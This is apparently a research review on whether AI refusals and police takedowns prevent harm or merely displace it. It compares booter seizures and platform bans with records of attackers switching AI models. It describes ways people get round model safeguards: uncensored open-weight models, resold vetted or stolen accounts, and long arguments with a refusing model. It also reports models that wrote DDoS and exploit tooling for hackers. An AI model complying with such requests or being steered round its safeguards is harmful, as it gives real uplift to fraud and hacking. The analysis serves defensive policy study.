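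*Booting the booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) covers five years of attacks up to 2019. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger international enforcement campaign that began in December 2022. Together, the two papers examine five attempts to disrupt the market.

| Measure | Fall in attacks | Duration of the fall | Where activity went |
|---|---|---|---|
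| Hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | Separate Discord and Telegram channels |
| Police close Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | Other booters |
| FBI seizes 15 sites, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | Mainly one surviving booter |
| Police seize 49 domains, December 2022 | 20–40% | About 6 weeks | Many small booters |
| Police seize 13 domains, May 2023 | No clear fall | None | The same booters under new names |

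Attacks fell for longest after the closure of a forum section where customers compared services and found new ones, which made switching harder across the whole market. Closing the largest booter left customers with plenty of others and affected attacks for only three weeks. In the Netherlands, whose police had led that operation, attacks more than doubled, probably in revenge. Earlier research found the same kind of backlash in Northern Ireland and Spain.

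*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) separately measured the effect of the 2018 seizures and also found only a temporary reduction. One booter quickly returned at a new address. Estimates of how long the reduction lasted depend partly on the statistical model. Vu and colleagues describe the 2018 recovery as about as fast as the one in 2023, although Collier and colleagues had estimated that the reduction lasted ten weeks.

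The 2022 campaign is especially useful because the seized addresses led to a page that the researchers ran, so they could see who still tried to visit. Police took down 48 booters, about half of those operating. Twenty-five returned, half of them within 19 hours and usually under nearly the same name, but they attracted 80 to 90 percent less traffic than before. Attacks still recovered, which suggests that they did not depend on those sites. One honeypot network recorded a fall from about 45,000 attacks a week to 25,000, then a rise above the earlier level within about six weeks.

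Most users therefore seem to have gone somewhere other than the revived sites. About a quarter of the internet addresses that reached the seized sites visited more than one, so at least some customers already knew of alternatives. The two largest booters survived both rounds of seizures but stayed about the same size. The recovery came from "a scattering of smaller services," according to the Cambridge researchers' *Taking Down Booters* on Light Blue Touchpaper. Some attackers may also have changed method, which the honeypots would miss because they detect only one family of attacks. After the 2018 seizures, attacks in that family leveled off while the totals booters advertised kept growing, and Collier and colleagues thought booters were moving to techniques outside it.

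The effect over a full year was small. If attacks fall by 20 to 40 percent for six weeks and then return to normal, the annual total falls by between 2 and 5 percent. Even this may overstate the effect of the seizures, since attacks often decline around Christmas without any police action. All 11 booters seized in a second round in May 2023 came back, and those that had also been seized in the first round had a newly registered address working after a median of only one hour.

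Two other measures made more difference for their cost. In 2017 and 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements telling people who looked for booters that DDoS attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months, while attacks on American targets continued to rise. The advertisements probably worked mainly on newcomers, who had no habit to displace. In the other measure, PayPal closed accounts linked to booters. Brunt, Pandey and McCoy (2017) found that at one large booter, only 11 percent of customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin. Buying cryptocurrency is not very difficult, but the extra effort stopped most of them from paying that booter again, though some may have moved to another that still took easier payments.

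### Darknet markets and banned communities

Darknet markets are websites, reachable only through anonymizing software, where vendors sell drugs and other illegal goods. In November 2014, an international police action called Operation Onymous closed several at once. *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?* (Décary-Hétu and Giommoni, 2017) found that the number of active dealers and, to a somewhat lesser extent, sales fell for about two months, but found no lasting effect.

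In July 2017, police set a trap based on where they expected displaced users to go. After the FBI closed AlphaBay, then the largest market, many of its users moved to a rival called Hansa, where Europol reported an eightfold rise in new registrations. Dutch police had secretly taken control of Hansa weeks earlier and were recording its users' messages and addresses. Britain's National Crime Agency tried something similar with fake booters in 2022, but these received only about 7,000 visits in two months, and most visitors left quickly.

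Bans of online communities raise the same question of displacement, although many of their members break no law. Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2017), in *You Can't Stay Here*, found that after Reddit banned two large hateful forums in 2015, many members stopped using their accounts, and those who stayed reduced their use of hate speech by at least 80 percent. But the study measured only activity on Reddit, so it would count members who moved their hate speech to another site as successes.

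Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2021), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, followed two other communities, the misogynist forum r/Incels and the Donald Trump supporters' forum r/The_Donald, to the websites they set up after Reddit acted against them. Both had fewer posts, active users and newcomers after the move. Among the Trump supporters, however, the remaining discussion became more toxic and showed more signs of radicalization. The displaced share was therefore below 1, but the relative harm of the remaining activity may have been above 1.

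The result was different for Parler, a social network popular with the American far right, which went offline in January 2021 when Amazon stopped hosting it. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) found that its users became more active on similar networks and their total activity on such sites did not decrease. Those networks already had an audience, whereas members of the banned Reddit forums had to gather on a new site that few outsiders would come across.

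Enforcement can also move activity to places where researchers and police see less of it. Pankow, Hutchings and Clayton (2025) report in *A ten-year review of the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre* that cybercrime forums have become less active as users move to chat channels, where messages often disappear. Anyone measuring crime by forum posts could easily mistake this move for a decline.

### When displacement is high

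Four conditions explain much of the difference between these cases.

- Switching cost: a drug dealer in Jersey City risked a fight by moving to another corner, while a Parler user needed only another account.
- Closeness of the substitute: in an Indian experiment that Blattman and colleagues cite, drunk drivers avoided police checkpoints by taking other roads, which got them home just as well.
- Commitment of the offender: people with a lasting motive are more likely to look for another way. When Bennett and Wright (1984) interviewed burglars, 43 percent said they would look for another target if something stopped them. Mexican drug traffickers, who had a whole business to protect, moved to neighboring municipalities when enforcement increased.
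- Visibility of the measure: thieves could avoid the trackers in Mexico, where they knew which models had them, but not the hidden ones in US cities.

We can't tell from these cases how much each condition contributes, because several usually change together. They do suggest that displacement can be limited even when switching is easy. Other means of suicide were easy to find in Britain in 1975, but few people used them in place of gas. The cases also suggest that displacement can occur even when people lack commitment. Booter customers were mostly unskilled and many were only casually interested, yet attacks recovered within weeks.

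Part of the explanation may be that booters are businesses. A burglar who meets a better lock has to find another house himself, but a booter customer who loses a service has other sellers competing to replace it. As long as demand remains, sellers have a reason to make switching easy, so they advertise, keep spare web addresses ready and offer free days to make up for interruptions. New customers can also replace those who quit, so attacks may recover even if many of the original users never return.

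Someone refused by an AI model is in a similar position to the booter customer, because companies compete to offer capable models, though most of these companies aren't seeking criminal customers.

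## Records of how attackers choose and change AI models

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) contains an unusually clear record of an attacker carrying on after a model refused to help. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead anyway.

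### The campaign against Takaichi

The user's request already contained most of a plan. Takaichi had publicly criticized human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. The user wanted to respond with negative comments about her, attacks on her immigration policy, complaints about the cost of living, accusations of far-right sympathies and anger over US tariffs. The sixth part of the plan was to spread good news about Inner Mongolia. The status report covered the first five parts. It also listed hashtags, which OpenAI's investigators used to find matching posts from late October on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv.

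Almost nobody saw those posts. By late November, the most popular video on a YouTube channel that used the hashtags had four views. The tweets typically had no likes or replies, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views. The investigators probably missed some of the campaign, because the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of its accounts in the first few days.

One refusal led to one replacement, so the displaced share was 1 in this case. The relative harm is harder to judge, because the campaign might have done better with ChatGPT's advice, but most of the unit's other work also reached few people. The user recorded more than 50,000 posts by the unit on Western platforms, and fewer than 150, or 0.3 percent, received over 300 shares or comments.

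Another of OpenAI's cases suggests that advice and good writing matter less than which account posts the message. A Russian operation used ChatGPT to write seven tweets from a single prompt, and investigators found six on X under different accounts. One got more than 150,000 views from an account with over 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views from an account with 827 followers. If reach depends mainly on the account, refusing to plan or write a message won't reduce its reach much. The platforms that deleted almost 200 accounts probably did more to limit the Takaichi campaign than ChatGPT's refusal did.

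It is unclear what the user turned to instead. The posts did not seem to come from OpenAI's models, but one Pixiv account labeled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, so the campaign may have used another company's image generator. The user's reports on the wider program also mention Chinese open-weight models running on the program's own computers. According to one monthly report, teams in the user's province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not confirm this, and nothing connects those models to the Takaichi plan. The user claimed the province had 300 people working on such operations, and any of them could have finished a plan that was already mostly written.

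OpenAI only learned that the campaign had gone ahead because the user came back to ChatGPT to edit the status report. If the user had taken the report to another model, OpenAI would have seen a refusal and no further requests, just as if the user had dropped the idea.

### Returning users and users of several models

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published four months earlier, describes a growing number of attackers who appeared to use several companies' models. Between February 2024 and the report's publication, OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks.

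A Russian influence operation called Stop News used ChatGPT to write scripts for short news videos aimed at African audiences, and then to describe each scene for a video generator, apparently one made by another company. The two tools were complements, since the video generator needed the scripts and scene descriptions. If ChatGPT had refused to write them, the operation would have produced fewer videos until it found another model that could write a short news script.

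A second group, which wrote in Chinese, used ChatGPT to draft phishing emails and fix malicious software. It also asked ChatGPT what more it could automate with DeepSeek. OpenAI banned the accounts and could not tell whether the group went ahead with that automation. The group had started looking into DeepSeek before it lost access to ChatGPT, much as some booter customers already knew of other sites when police seized the one they used.

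The third case comes closest to a recorded move between companies. In 2024, OpenAI disrupted an influence operation that it called A2Z. In 2025, Anthropic, which makes Claude, exposed another operation. OpenAI used the details Anthropic published to link both operations to the same actor, which it could not have done from its own records. The order of events fits a move from ChatGPT to Claude after a ban, but the actor may have been using both models all along.

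Other users return to the company that banned them. Stop News came back after OpenAI first exposed it in October 2024. Large scam centers very often try to start again after a ban and change some of their habits to avoid detection. A scammer who opens a new account has evaded the safeguard rather than moved to another target, so the ban prevents only the fraud the scammer would have committed before returning. OpenAI doesn't say how long scammers take to return.

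A returning operation may also change its methods. Stop News relied heavily on AI-generated images before OpenAI exposed it. Afterward it used ChatGPT mostly for text and put more effort into video. The French government agency VIGINUM found that the operation's use of AI images dropped sharply after OpenAI and Meta published their findings. The operation's YouTube channel still gained about 255,000 views across 50 videos, so counting only images would have overstated how well exposure worked.

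OpenAI selected these cases, so they can show that attackers sometimes return or use several models, but not how often. The company also has an interest in showing that it catches people. Its account of the Takaichi campaign is more credible because it has less reason to publicize cases that would make its refusals look pointless.

### Chat logs that hackers left exposed

Coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex store logs of a user's requests on the user's own computer. Some hackers accidentally exposed these logs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*. In August 2026, Cisco's threat research group, Cisco Talos, published an analysis of a large collection of them. Because the logs are stored on the attacker's computer, they can show an attacker switching from one company's model to another, which neither company would see in full.

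A Spanish-speaking hacker built an AI agent to look for weaknesses in small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram, many of them involving cryptocurrency. The first model resisted the requests, and the hacker spent a long time trying to get it to comply. The hacker then switched to an "uncensored" model, one altered to rarely refuse, and it did the work quickly.

The replacement attack was also serious. In at least one case, the agent copied an app's database, which held records of more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallets, and prepared a withdrawal. Relative harm may therefore have been close to 1, and the hacker's only visible loss from switching was the time wasted on the first model.

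Most of the hackers had no need to switch models, because the ones they were already using complied immediately or after little resistance. Axios reports that most of these models were closed. Cisco Talos concluded that guardrails (misuse safeguards) had provided little protection.

The hackers stayed because getting around the safeguard was easier than leaving, so their staying doesn't show that switching is difficult or that they are loyal to one model. If AI companies made their refusals much firmer, more hackers might switch, as the Spanish speaker did. A low rate of switching under weak safeguards is therefore a poor guide to the share of hackers that strong ones would displace.

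At least one hacker argued for a long time with a model that had stopped helping. The hacker controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions and wanted to use them for DDoS attacks. The model wrote the basic attack software, then began refusing as the real purpose became clear. Judging by the questions in the log, the hacker seems to have understood little about programming and may not have known how to set up a different model. The refusals came too late to prevent much, because the basic software already worked.

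Throughout the logs, novices produced tools that worked but that they couldn't improve or repair, while experienced hackers built elaborate systems for breaking into computers. An unskilled person might get less from an uncensored model than from a better closed one, so the harm done after a switch, relative to before it, could be lower for novices than for experts. The logs include too few documented switches to test this.

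The logs also overrepresent people who stayed with closed models. They come from cloud-based coding tools, so a hacker who ran an open-weight model on a private machine with different software was less likely to appear. The logs overrepresent careless hackers as well. Cisco sells security products, which gives it a commercial reason to tell customers not to rely on AI companies' safeguards. Even so, Talos had copies of the attackers' requests and the models' replies, which are better evidence of behavior than what hackers say about themselves.

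### What hackers say about their options

People who post on cybercrime forums often explain why they prefer one AI model to another. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) is the largest study of these discussions. The researchers searched a collection of more than 100 million posts for words related to AI and found 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and December 2025. Two of the researchers read about 3,200 threads closely, and one read over 20,000 more discussions. They later extended the sample to July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 threads.

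Because the search terms included common words such as "model" and "prompt," far fewer threads than the search returned are about choosing a model or getting around its safeguards. The conclusions on those subjects are based mainly on the researchers' reading of the threads.

They report that in 2023 and early 2024, forum users were excited about chatbots that sellers advertised as built for crime, such as WormGPT. Most posts about these products were requests for free access, and there was little sign that anyone found the products useful. People who said they had developed one admitted that it was just an unrestricted chatbot based on a freely available model, and that ChatGPT could do as well or better.

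Users then became interested in making mainstream models ignore their safeguards. From late 2024, they complained that working methods were hard to find and usually lasted a week or less. Many began to recommend open-weight models that they could run offline, where no company could tighten the safeguards. But these models were slower, needed expensive hardware and gave much worse results. Hughes and colleagues concluded that safeguards were making AI harder to use for cybercrime, especially for beginners. They also argued that even a safeguard that individuals can get around may stop people from building a large, reliable business on the model.

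If this is right, some users did switch, but relative harm was well below 1 because the replacement was worse. The evidence that users switched is stronger than the evidence that harm fell. Complaints show that the safeguards were a nuisance, but we can't tell from them how many crimes the safeguards prevented. The study also found that beginners had little use for AI coding tools because the forums already offered plenty of ready-made attack scripts. AI may therefore have had little effect on hacking partly because it offered little uplift, which would have been true with or without safeguards.

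Posts from 2026 show forum users adopting Claude in large numbers from January, even though members of other forums had described it a year earlier as one of the hardest models to misuse. They mostly used it for ordinary programming, which a criminal business needs as much as a legal one does and which gives a model little reason to refuse. Attackers can therefore choose a model for each task, and may use a strict closed model for a website or customer database and a less restricted one for the few steps the first would refuse.

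When a model refuses a request, the attacker may only have to find another way to do that one task. An account ban also takes away the model's help with the attacker's ordinary work, so it is more disruptive if the attacker can't easily get another account.

Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, used a much smaller and more selective sample. From 12,707 threads dating from the first seven months of 2025, they kept 163 conversations from 21 forums. Some of these forums admit only invited or vetted members, whereas the other study covered forums that anyone can join. Legal AI products came up in 61 conversations, of which 52 percent mentioned ChatGPT, 28 percent DeepSeek and 20 percent Claude. These figures measure attention rather than use, since someone may mention ChatGPT only to complain about it.

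Forum members said they preferred open models because they expected fewer refusals and because they could run the models on their own computers, where no company could watch them. A hacker who knows that a company monitors accounts may leave before the model has refused anything, though most discussion of switching concerns refusals.

Other members replied that open models were too weak to be useful. One told people to stop recommending them, saying a home computer would never provide even one percent of the speed and power of a commercial service. That was an exaggeration, and it was about the models of mid-2025. Open-weight models have kept improving, so direct tests are needed to measure how far they lag behind closed ones.

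Dupont and colleagues warn that some forum posts may have come from undercover security analysts, who need to join discussions to keep their cover. Successful criminals also have reasons to keep their best methods to themselves, so if an open model worked very well for a profitable fraud, the forums would still be full of complaints from those who had failed.

*What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums*, by the security company ReliaQuest, describes a clearer move toward open models. Attackers still want the best closed models for high-quality work, but their more lasting preference seems to be shifting to uncensored open-weight models such as Qwen, Dolphin and Mistral. They accept weaker results because the model behaves predictably and no company can cut them off. Some forums have threads dedicated to ranking uncensored models. ReliaQuest still thinks safeguards are worthwhile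 if they push attackers onto worse models.

ReliaQuest's conclusion seems to conflict with the Talos logs, in which most hackers stayed with closed models. But a hacker whose closed model complies has no reason to ask a forum for an alternative, so forum posts will overrepresent hackers whose models refused. The logs have the opposite bias because they come from cloud tools. ReliaQuest also cites individual posts rather than counts, so its evidence doesn't show how large the shift is.

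### Buying someone else's access

An attacker can also stay with a closed model by using an account in someone else's name. Hughes and colleagues found an active trade in chatbot accounts, as well as requests for help getting around bans, similar to those forum users used to make about social media. Many buyers wanted cheaper access or higher usage limits, so the size of this trade doesn't show how many people were evading a ban.

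Others avoid paying. Some hackers in the Talos logs appeared to be using accounts and access keys stolen from businesses. One Chinese-speaking hacker tried to use hosted AI models without paying, through a service that passes requests on to several companies.

The most valuable accounts are those that an AI developer has approved for fewer restrictions. Developers offer them to security professionals who have proved their identity, because defenders also need to study attacks. In one thread that ReliaQuest found, a hacker argued that such an account was the only stable option, and better than a smarter model with ordinary restrictions. Several people asked how to get one, and one said he had already paid $500. A seller then offered accounts for $140 and gradually raised the price to $600, citing high demand.

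Buying a vetted account resembles the cocaine traffickers' use of port employees in Rotterdam, because the buyer needs someone else to pass the identity check. A company can respond by monitoring what customers do after it approves them, just as a port can monitor its staff.

The forum studies give several prices for getting around restrictions or fees.

| What sellers offered | Advertised price | Source |
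|---|---|---|
| Copy of the criminal chatbot WormGPT | $15 or $50 a month | ReliaQuest |
| Google's top AI subscription, normally $250 a month | $80 per account | Dupont and colleagues |
| Access keys for several companies' models | 80 percent below the official price | ReliaQuest |
| Account vetted for security work | $140, later up to $600 | ReliaQuest |
| Fake nude image of a real woman, made with AI | $1 each, or $75 for 90 | Hughes and colleagues |

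These prices roughly indicate the monetary part of switching costs. $600 is trivial for a gang that extorts millions from companies but prohibitive for a teenager who pays a few dollars a month for a booter. An identity check could therefore stop many casual users while barely slowing a professional group. If anyone did pay $600, that would suggest free open-weight models were not good enough for that buyer, or at least not easy for them to run.

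But nobody has verified the sales of vetted accounts. Hughes and colleagues noticed a marked increase in 2026 in scams offering fake access to Claude, so some buyers probably received nothing. The risk of being cheated adds to the switching cost. If one seller in three disappears with the money, a buyer who keeps trying will pay for 1.5 accounts on average to get one that works, so a $600 account will cost about $900.

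The strongest sign that attackers are using these alternatives successfully comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that helps organizations defend against cyberattacks. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said attackers' costs had fallen largely because hacking frameworks, which direct AI agents through an attack, were widely available together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers." An API lets software send requests to a model, so these resellers sell access to a company's model for AI agents to use, just as others sell accounts for people to use.

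The NCSC's evidence comes from incidents that organizations reported, so unlike the forum studies it concerns real attacks. But an investigator who finds that an attacker used an open model usually can't tell whether the attacker chose it first or turned to it after another model refused. The rise in attacks also doesn't measure displacement, because the total would have stayed about the same if attackers had only moved from closed models to open ones. Something else must have brought in new attacks or made existing attackers more productive, and cheaper tools would do both.

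The agency's description of open models as capable also differs from the forum complaints of 2025. This is probably partly because the models improved, and it may also be partly because these attacks were not very demanding. The NCSC said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that their tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker would lack. Searching thousands of computers for a known mistake doesn't require the best available model. For attacks like these, relative harm may already be close to 1, even if closed models are still much better at harder work.

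### The people who gave up

None of these sources gives a displaced share, because none of them follows people who were refused and then did nothing.

Suppose a model refuses 100 people who each want to carry out one attack. Forty get around the refusal and attack anyway, so the safeguard prevents 60 attacks with that model. Of the other 60 people, 20 attack with an open-weight model instead, 10 use a ready-made hacking tool, and 30 give up. Thirty attacks by other means replace the 60 prevented, so the displaced share is 0.5.

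The company would detect some of the 40 and hear nothing from the other 60. If it treated that silence as success, it would put the displaced share at zero. A researcher who recovered chat logs or read forums might find some of the 30 who switched, but would have no reason to come across the 30 who quit. By counting only people who were still active, the researcher would find one replacement for every prevented attack and put the displaced share at 1. The Takaichi campaign and the Spanish-speaking hacker are cases of this second kind. They prove that switching happens, but adding more cases like them would not make an estimate of the displaced share more accurate.

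Booters were easier to study because researchers could count attacks across the whole market. Nobody has a similar count of all AI-assisted fraud or hacking, partly because a phishing email written by one model looks much like an email written by another.

These records also come almost entirely from propagandists, fraudsters and hackers, who can try again the next day if an attempt fails. They provide little evidence about terrorists, who rarely appear in them, or about someone who needs help with a single attack and has no forum to consult.

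The best hint that many people give up when an image generator refuses them is the surge in abuse when Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, began to produce sexualized images of real people for ordinary users in early 2026. The abuse was widespread enough that people called for a ban on the whole platform. Yet anyone determined to get such an image could already buy one, because forum sellers were offering fake nude images of real women for a dollar each as early as 2023. If everyone refused by other image generators had gone to those sellers, Grok should have made much less difference. Hughes and colleagues see the contrast as evidence that safeguards limit this kind of harm even when determined people can get around them. However, they did not count images before and after the change, and the publicity around Grok probably gave some people the idea of making such images.

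## Tests of how good the alternative AI models are

If a model refuses someone and they switch to another, the harm depends largely on how good the other model is. Forum users complained in 2025 that open-weight models were too weak to be worth the trouble, and government institutes and independent researchers have since measured how far behind these models are.

Suppose an attack does the same damage whenever it succeeds. An attacker would succeed 60 percent of the time with the best closed model if it didn't refuse, and succeeds 20 percent of the time with the best model that doesn't refuse. Relative harm (r) is then one third, so the refusal keeps two thirds of its benefit even if everyone it turns away switches. If a new open-weight model raises the 20 percent to 50, r rises to 0.83 and the refusal keeps only a sixth of its benefit, although the safeguard hasn't changed. Only the best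 available substitute matters, because an attacker who knows of it has no reason to use a worse one. It will often be an open-weight model, but it could also be a closed model with weak safeguards.

The capability lag, the number of months open-weight models take to match a leading closed model, is therefore a rough guide to how long a safeguard on that closed model stays useful.

### How many months behind

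In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first estimate of how far these models lag in hacking ability. Testers gave models five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks. The easiest suited a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest needed ten or more years of experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

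The second test was a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack took 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, and V4 Pro did worse than a less capable Claude model seven months older than itself. AISI estimated the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

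The open-weight models were also cheaper. At list prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4 Pro cost $0.28. So an attacker with easy targets might choose an open-weight model to save money, even if Claude had never refused them.

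The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, also rated the model's hacking ability on par with Opus 4.6 in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), but put its overall ability on par with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Of 285 difficult hacking puzzles, GLM-5.2 solved 39 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 70.5 percent. CAISI estimated that V4 Pro would solve 32 percent, from results on only some of them.

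Later in July the two institutes tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models. K3 completed the attack in one run out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models had completed it in six and seven.

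In August Z.ai released GLM-5.3, and two months later the research group Epoch AI ranked it the best open-weight model for hacking. Barry reports the lag behind closed models in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind that estimate. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April), while the two leading closed models had reached 171. They warn that some of these scores rest on only a few tests. Lyptus Research separately estimated the lag in hacking at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder.

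The gap looks smaller for general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on December 3 the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

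| Estimate | Ability tested | Open-weight model | Lag | Counted up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months | Model's release |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months | Model's release |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | Model's release |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days | Model's release |
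| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | December 3, 2026 |

### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because the researchers stopped counting on different dates. A lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, which is why Raschka's figure for Kimi rose from 64 days to 93 in a month. Epoch AI counted to October and got six to seven months. When GLM-5.3 came out in August, the closed models with similar scores were only four or five months old, which is close to the lag AISI and CAISI had found for GLM-5.3's predecessor. The estimates for hacking therefore agree more closely than they seem to, and Epoch AI's higher number doesn't show that open-weight models fell further behind over the summer.

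It is less clear whether open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in general. Epoch AI's figures suggest they are, but CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2. The lag also varies between ordinary skills. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

Public tests may also overstate how good open-weight models are. On a well-known public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On a test that CAISI wrote and kept private, they scored 42 and 78. A developer can train a model on problems like those in a public test, which raises its score more than its ability. Some of the drop may instead be because the private test is harder. But Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, and it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private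 test.

Z.ai's figures for GLM-5.3 were also more favorable than the outside estimates. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the model scored 84.5 percent on a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In Epoch AI's index, which combines several tests, it scored slightly below the older GPT-5.5.

Results also depend on the testers' budget. Lyptus measured how long a hacking task could be, in hours of human work, before a model usually failed at it. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex went from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when the researchers let it process five times as much text. Open-weight models would compare better at equal cost than when each model processes the same amount of text, because one Opus run on AISI's network costs as much as about 70 runs with V4 Pro. But extra runs don't help if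 the model always gets stuck at the same step.

### From months to relative harm

A short lag can still mean a large difference in ability if closed models have just improved quickly. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February, but in April Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which AISI counted among the largest jumps it had seen. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21 percent and Mythos Preview at 57 percent.

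CAISI switched off the closed models' filters before measuring what they could do. The scores therefore poorly reflect what an ordinary user gets from a closed model, but they are the right comparison for r, which depends on what the attacker could have done without the safeguard.

Even in a direct comparison, r depends on the attack, and the same substitute can be nearly useless for one and fairly good for another. If harm rose in proportion to the number of steps completed on the simulated network, Kimi K3's average of 17 against 28.5 would make r about 0.6. If only a complete attack did any harm, K3's one success in ten against six or seven would make r about 0.15. If the attacker needed an exploit that gives full control of the target, r would be zero, because K3 produced none on the 41 ExploitBench tasks while the leading models averaged 20. These ratios are rough. With only ten runs,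 K3's true success rate could be below 1 percent or above 40.

GLM-5.3 closed much of the gap that Mythos Preview had opened. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and gave it only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic's researchers, compares the two models. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On a second test, with 100 tasks drawn from open-source software, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4 percent of the time and Mythos Preview 6 percent. Those results would put r at about 0.9 on the first test and 0.7 on the second, for attackers who wanted to do exactly what the tests measured.

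Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in describing a free rival as dangerous. But Epoch AI, which sells no models of this kind, reached a similar view of GLM-5.3 on real software. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six recent releases of the Firefox browser, and that each attack needed about $1,000 of computing.

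Uren (2026) argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that restricting closed models was pointless. The claim was premature, because the best open-weight model then scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, but the case for it was much stronger by September. By then the restriction had given defenders about four months, and Fasano and colleagues say those with early access found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. A safeguard that lasts four months can be worth having if people use the time to fix the vulnerabilities an attacker would have exploited.

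### How readily the alternatives help

An alternative model raises r only if it complies with attackers' requests. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests that CAISI gave it, even when the testers used publicly known jailbreaks. But it refused none of CAISI's ten exploit-development tasks, which stated no criminal purpose. A refusal rate can therefore reflect how the tester worded the requests more than how much help an attacker could get.

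This probably explains why another evaluation's results look much worse. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks that had both peaceful and harmful uses. In CAISI's biology tests, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often than the US models did and less often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored only whether the models answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct, so a model could score high partly on wrong answers.

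Safeguards on other open-weight models also did little to stop testers. V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but this barely slowed the testers, and Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks in the joint assessment. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards, so its refusal rate matters only for users who leave the safeguards in place.

AISI researchers made the most detailed comparison of models with and without safeguards, but it covered fraud rather than hacking. Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, ran 20,088 evaluations on 14 models. Each conversation had twelve fixed messages asking for help with a romance scam, identity theft, or impersonating a company's chief executive. The requests were openly criminal in half the conversations and came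 with an innocent reason in the other half. Another AI model graded each reply from 1 (a refusal) to 6, on how usable it was and on whether it offered more than a web search would.

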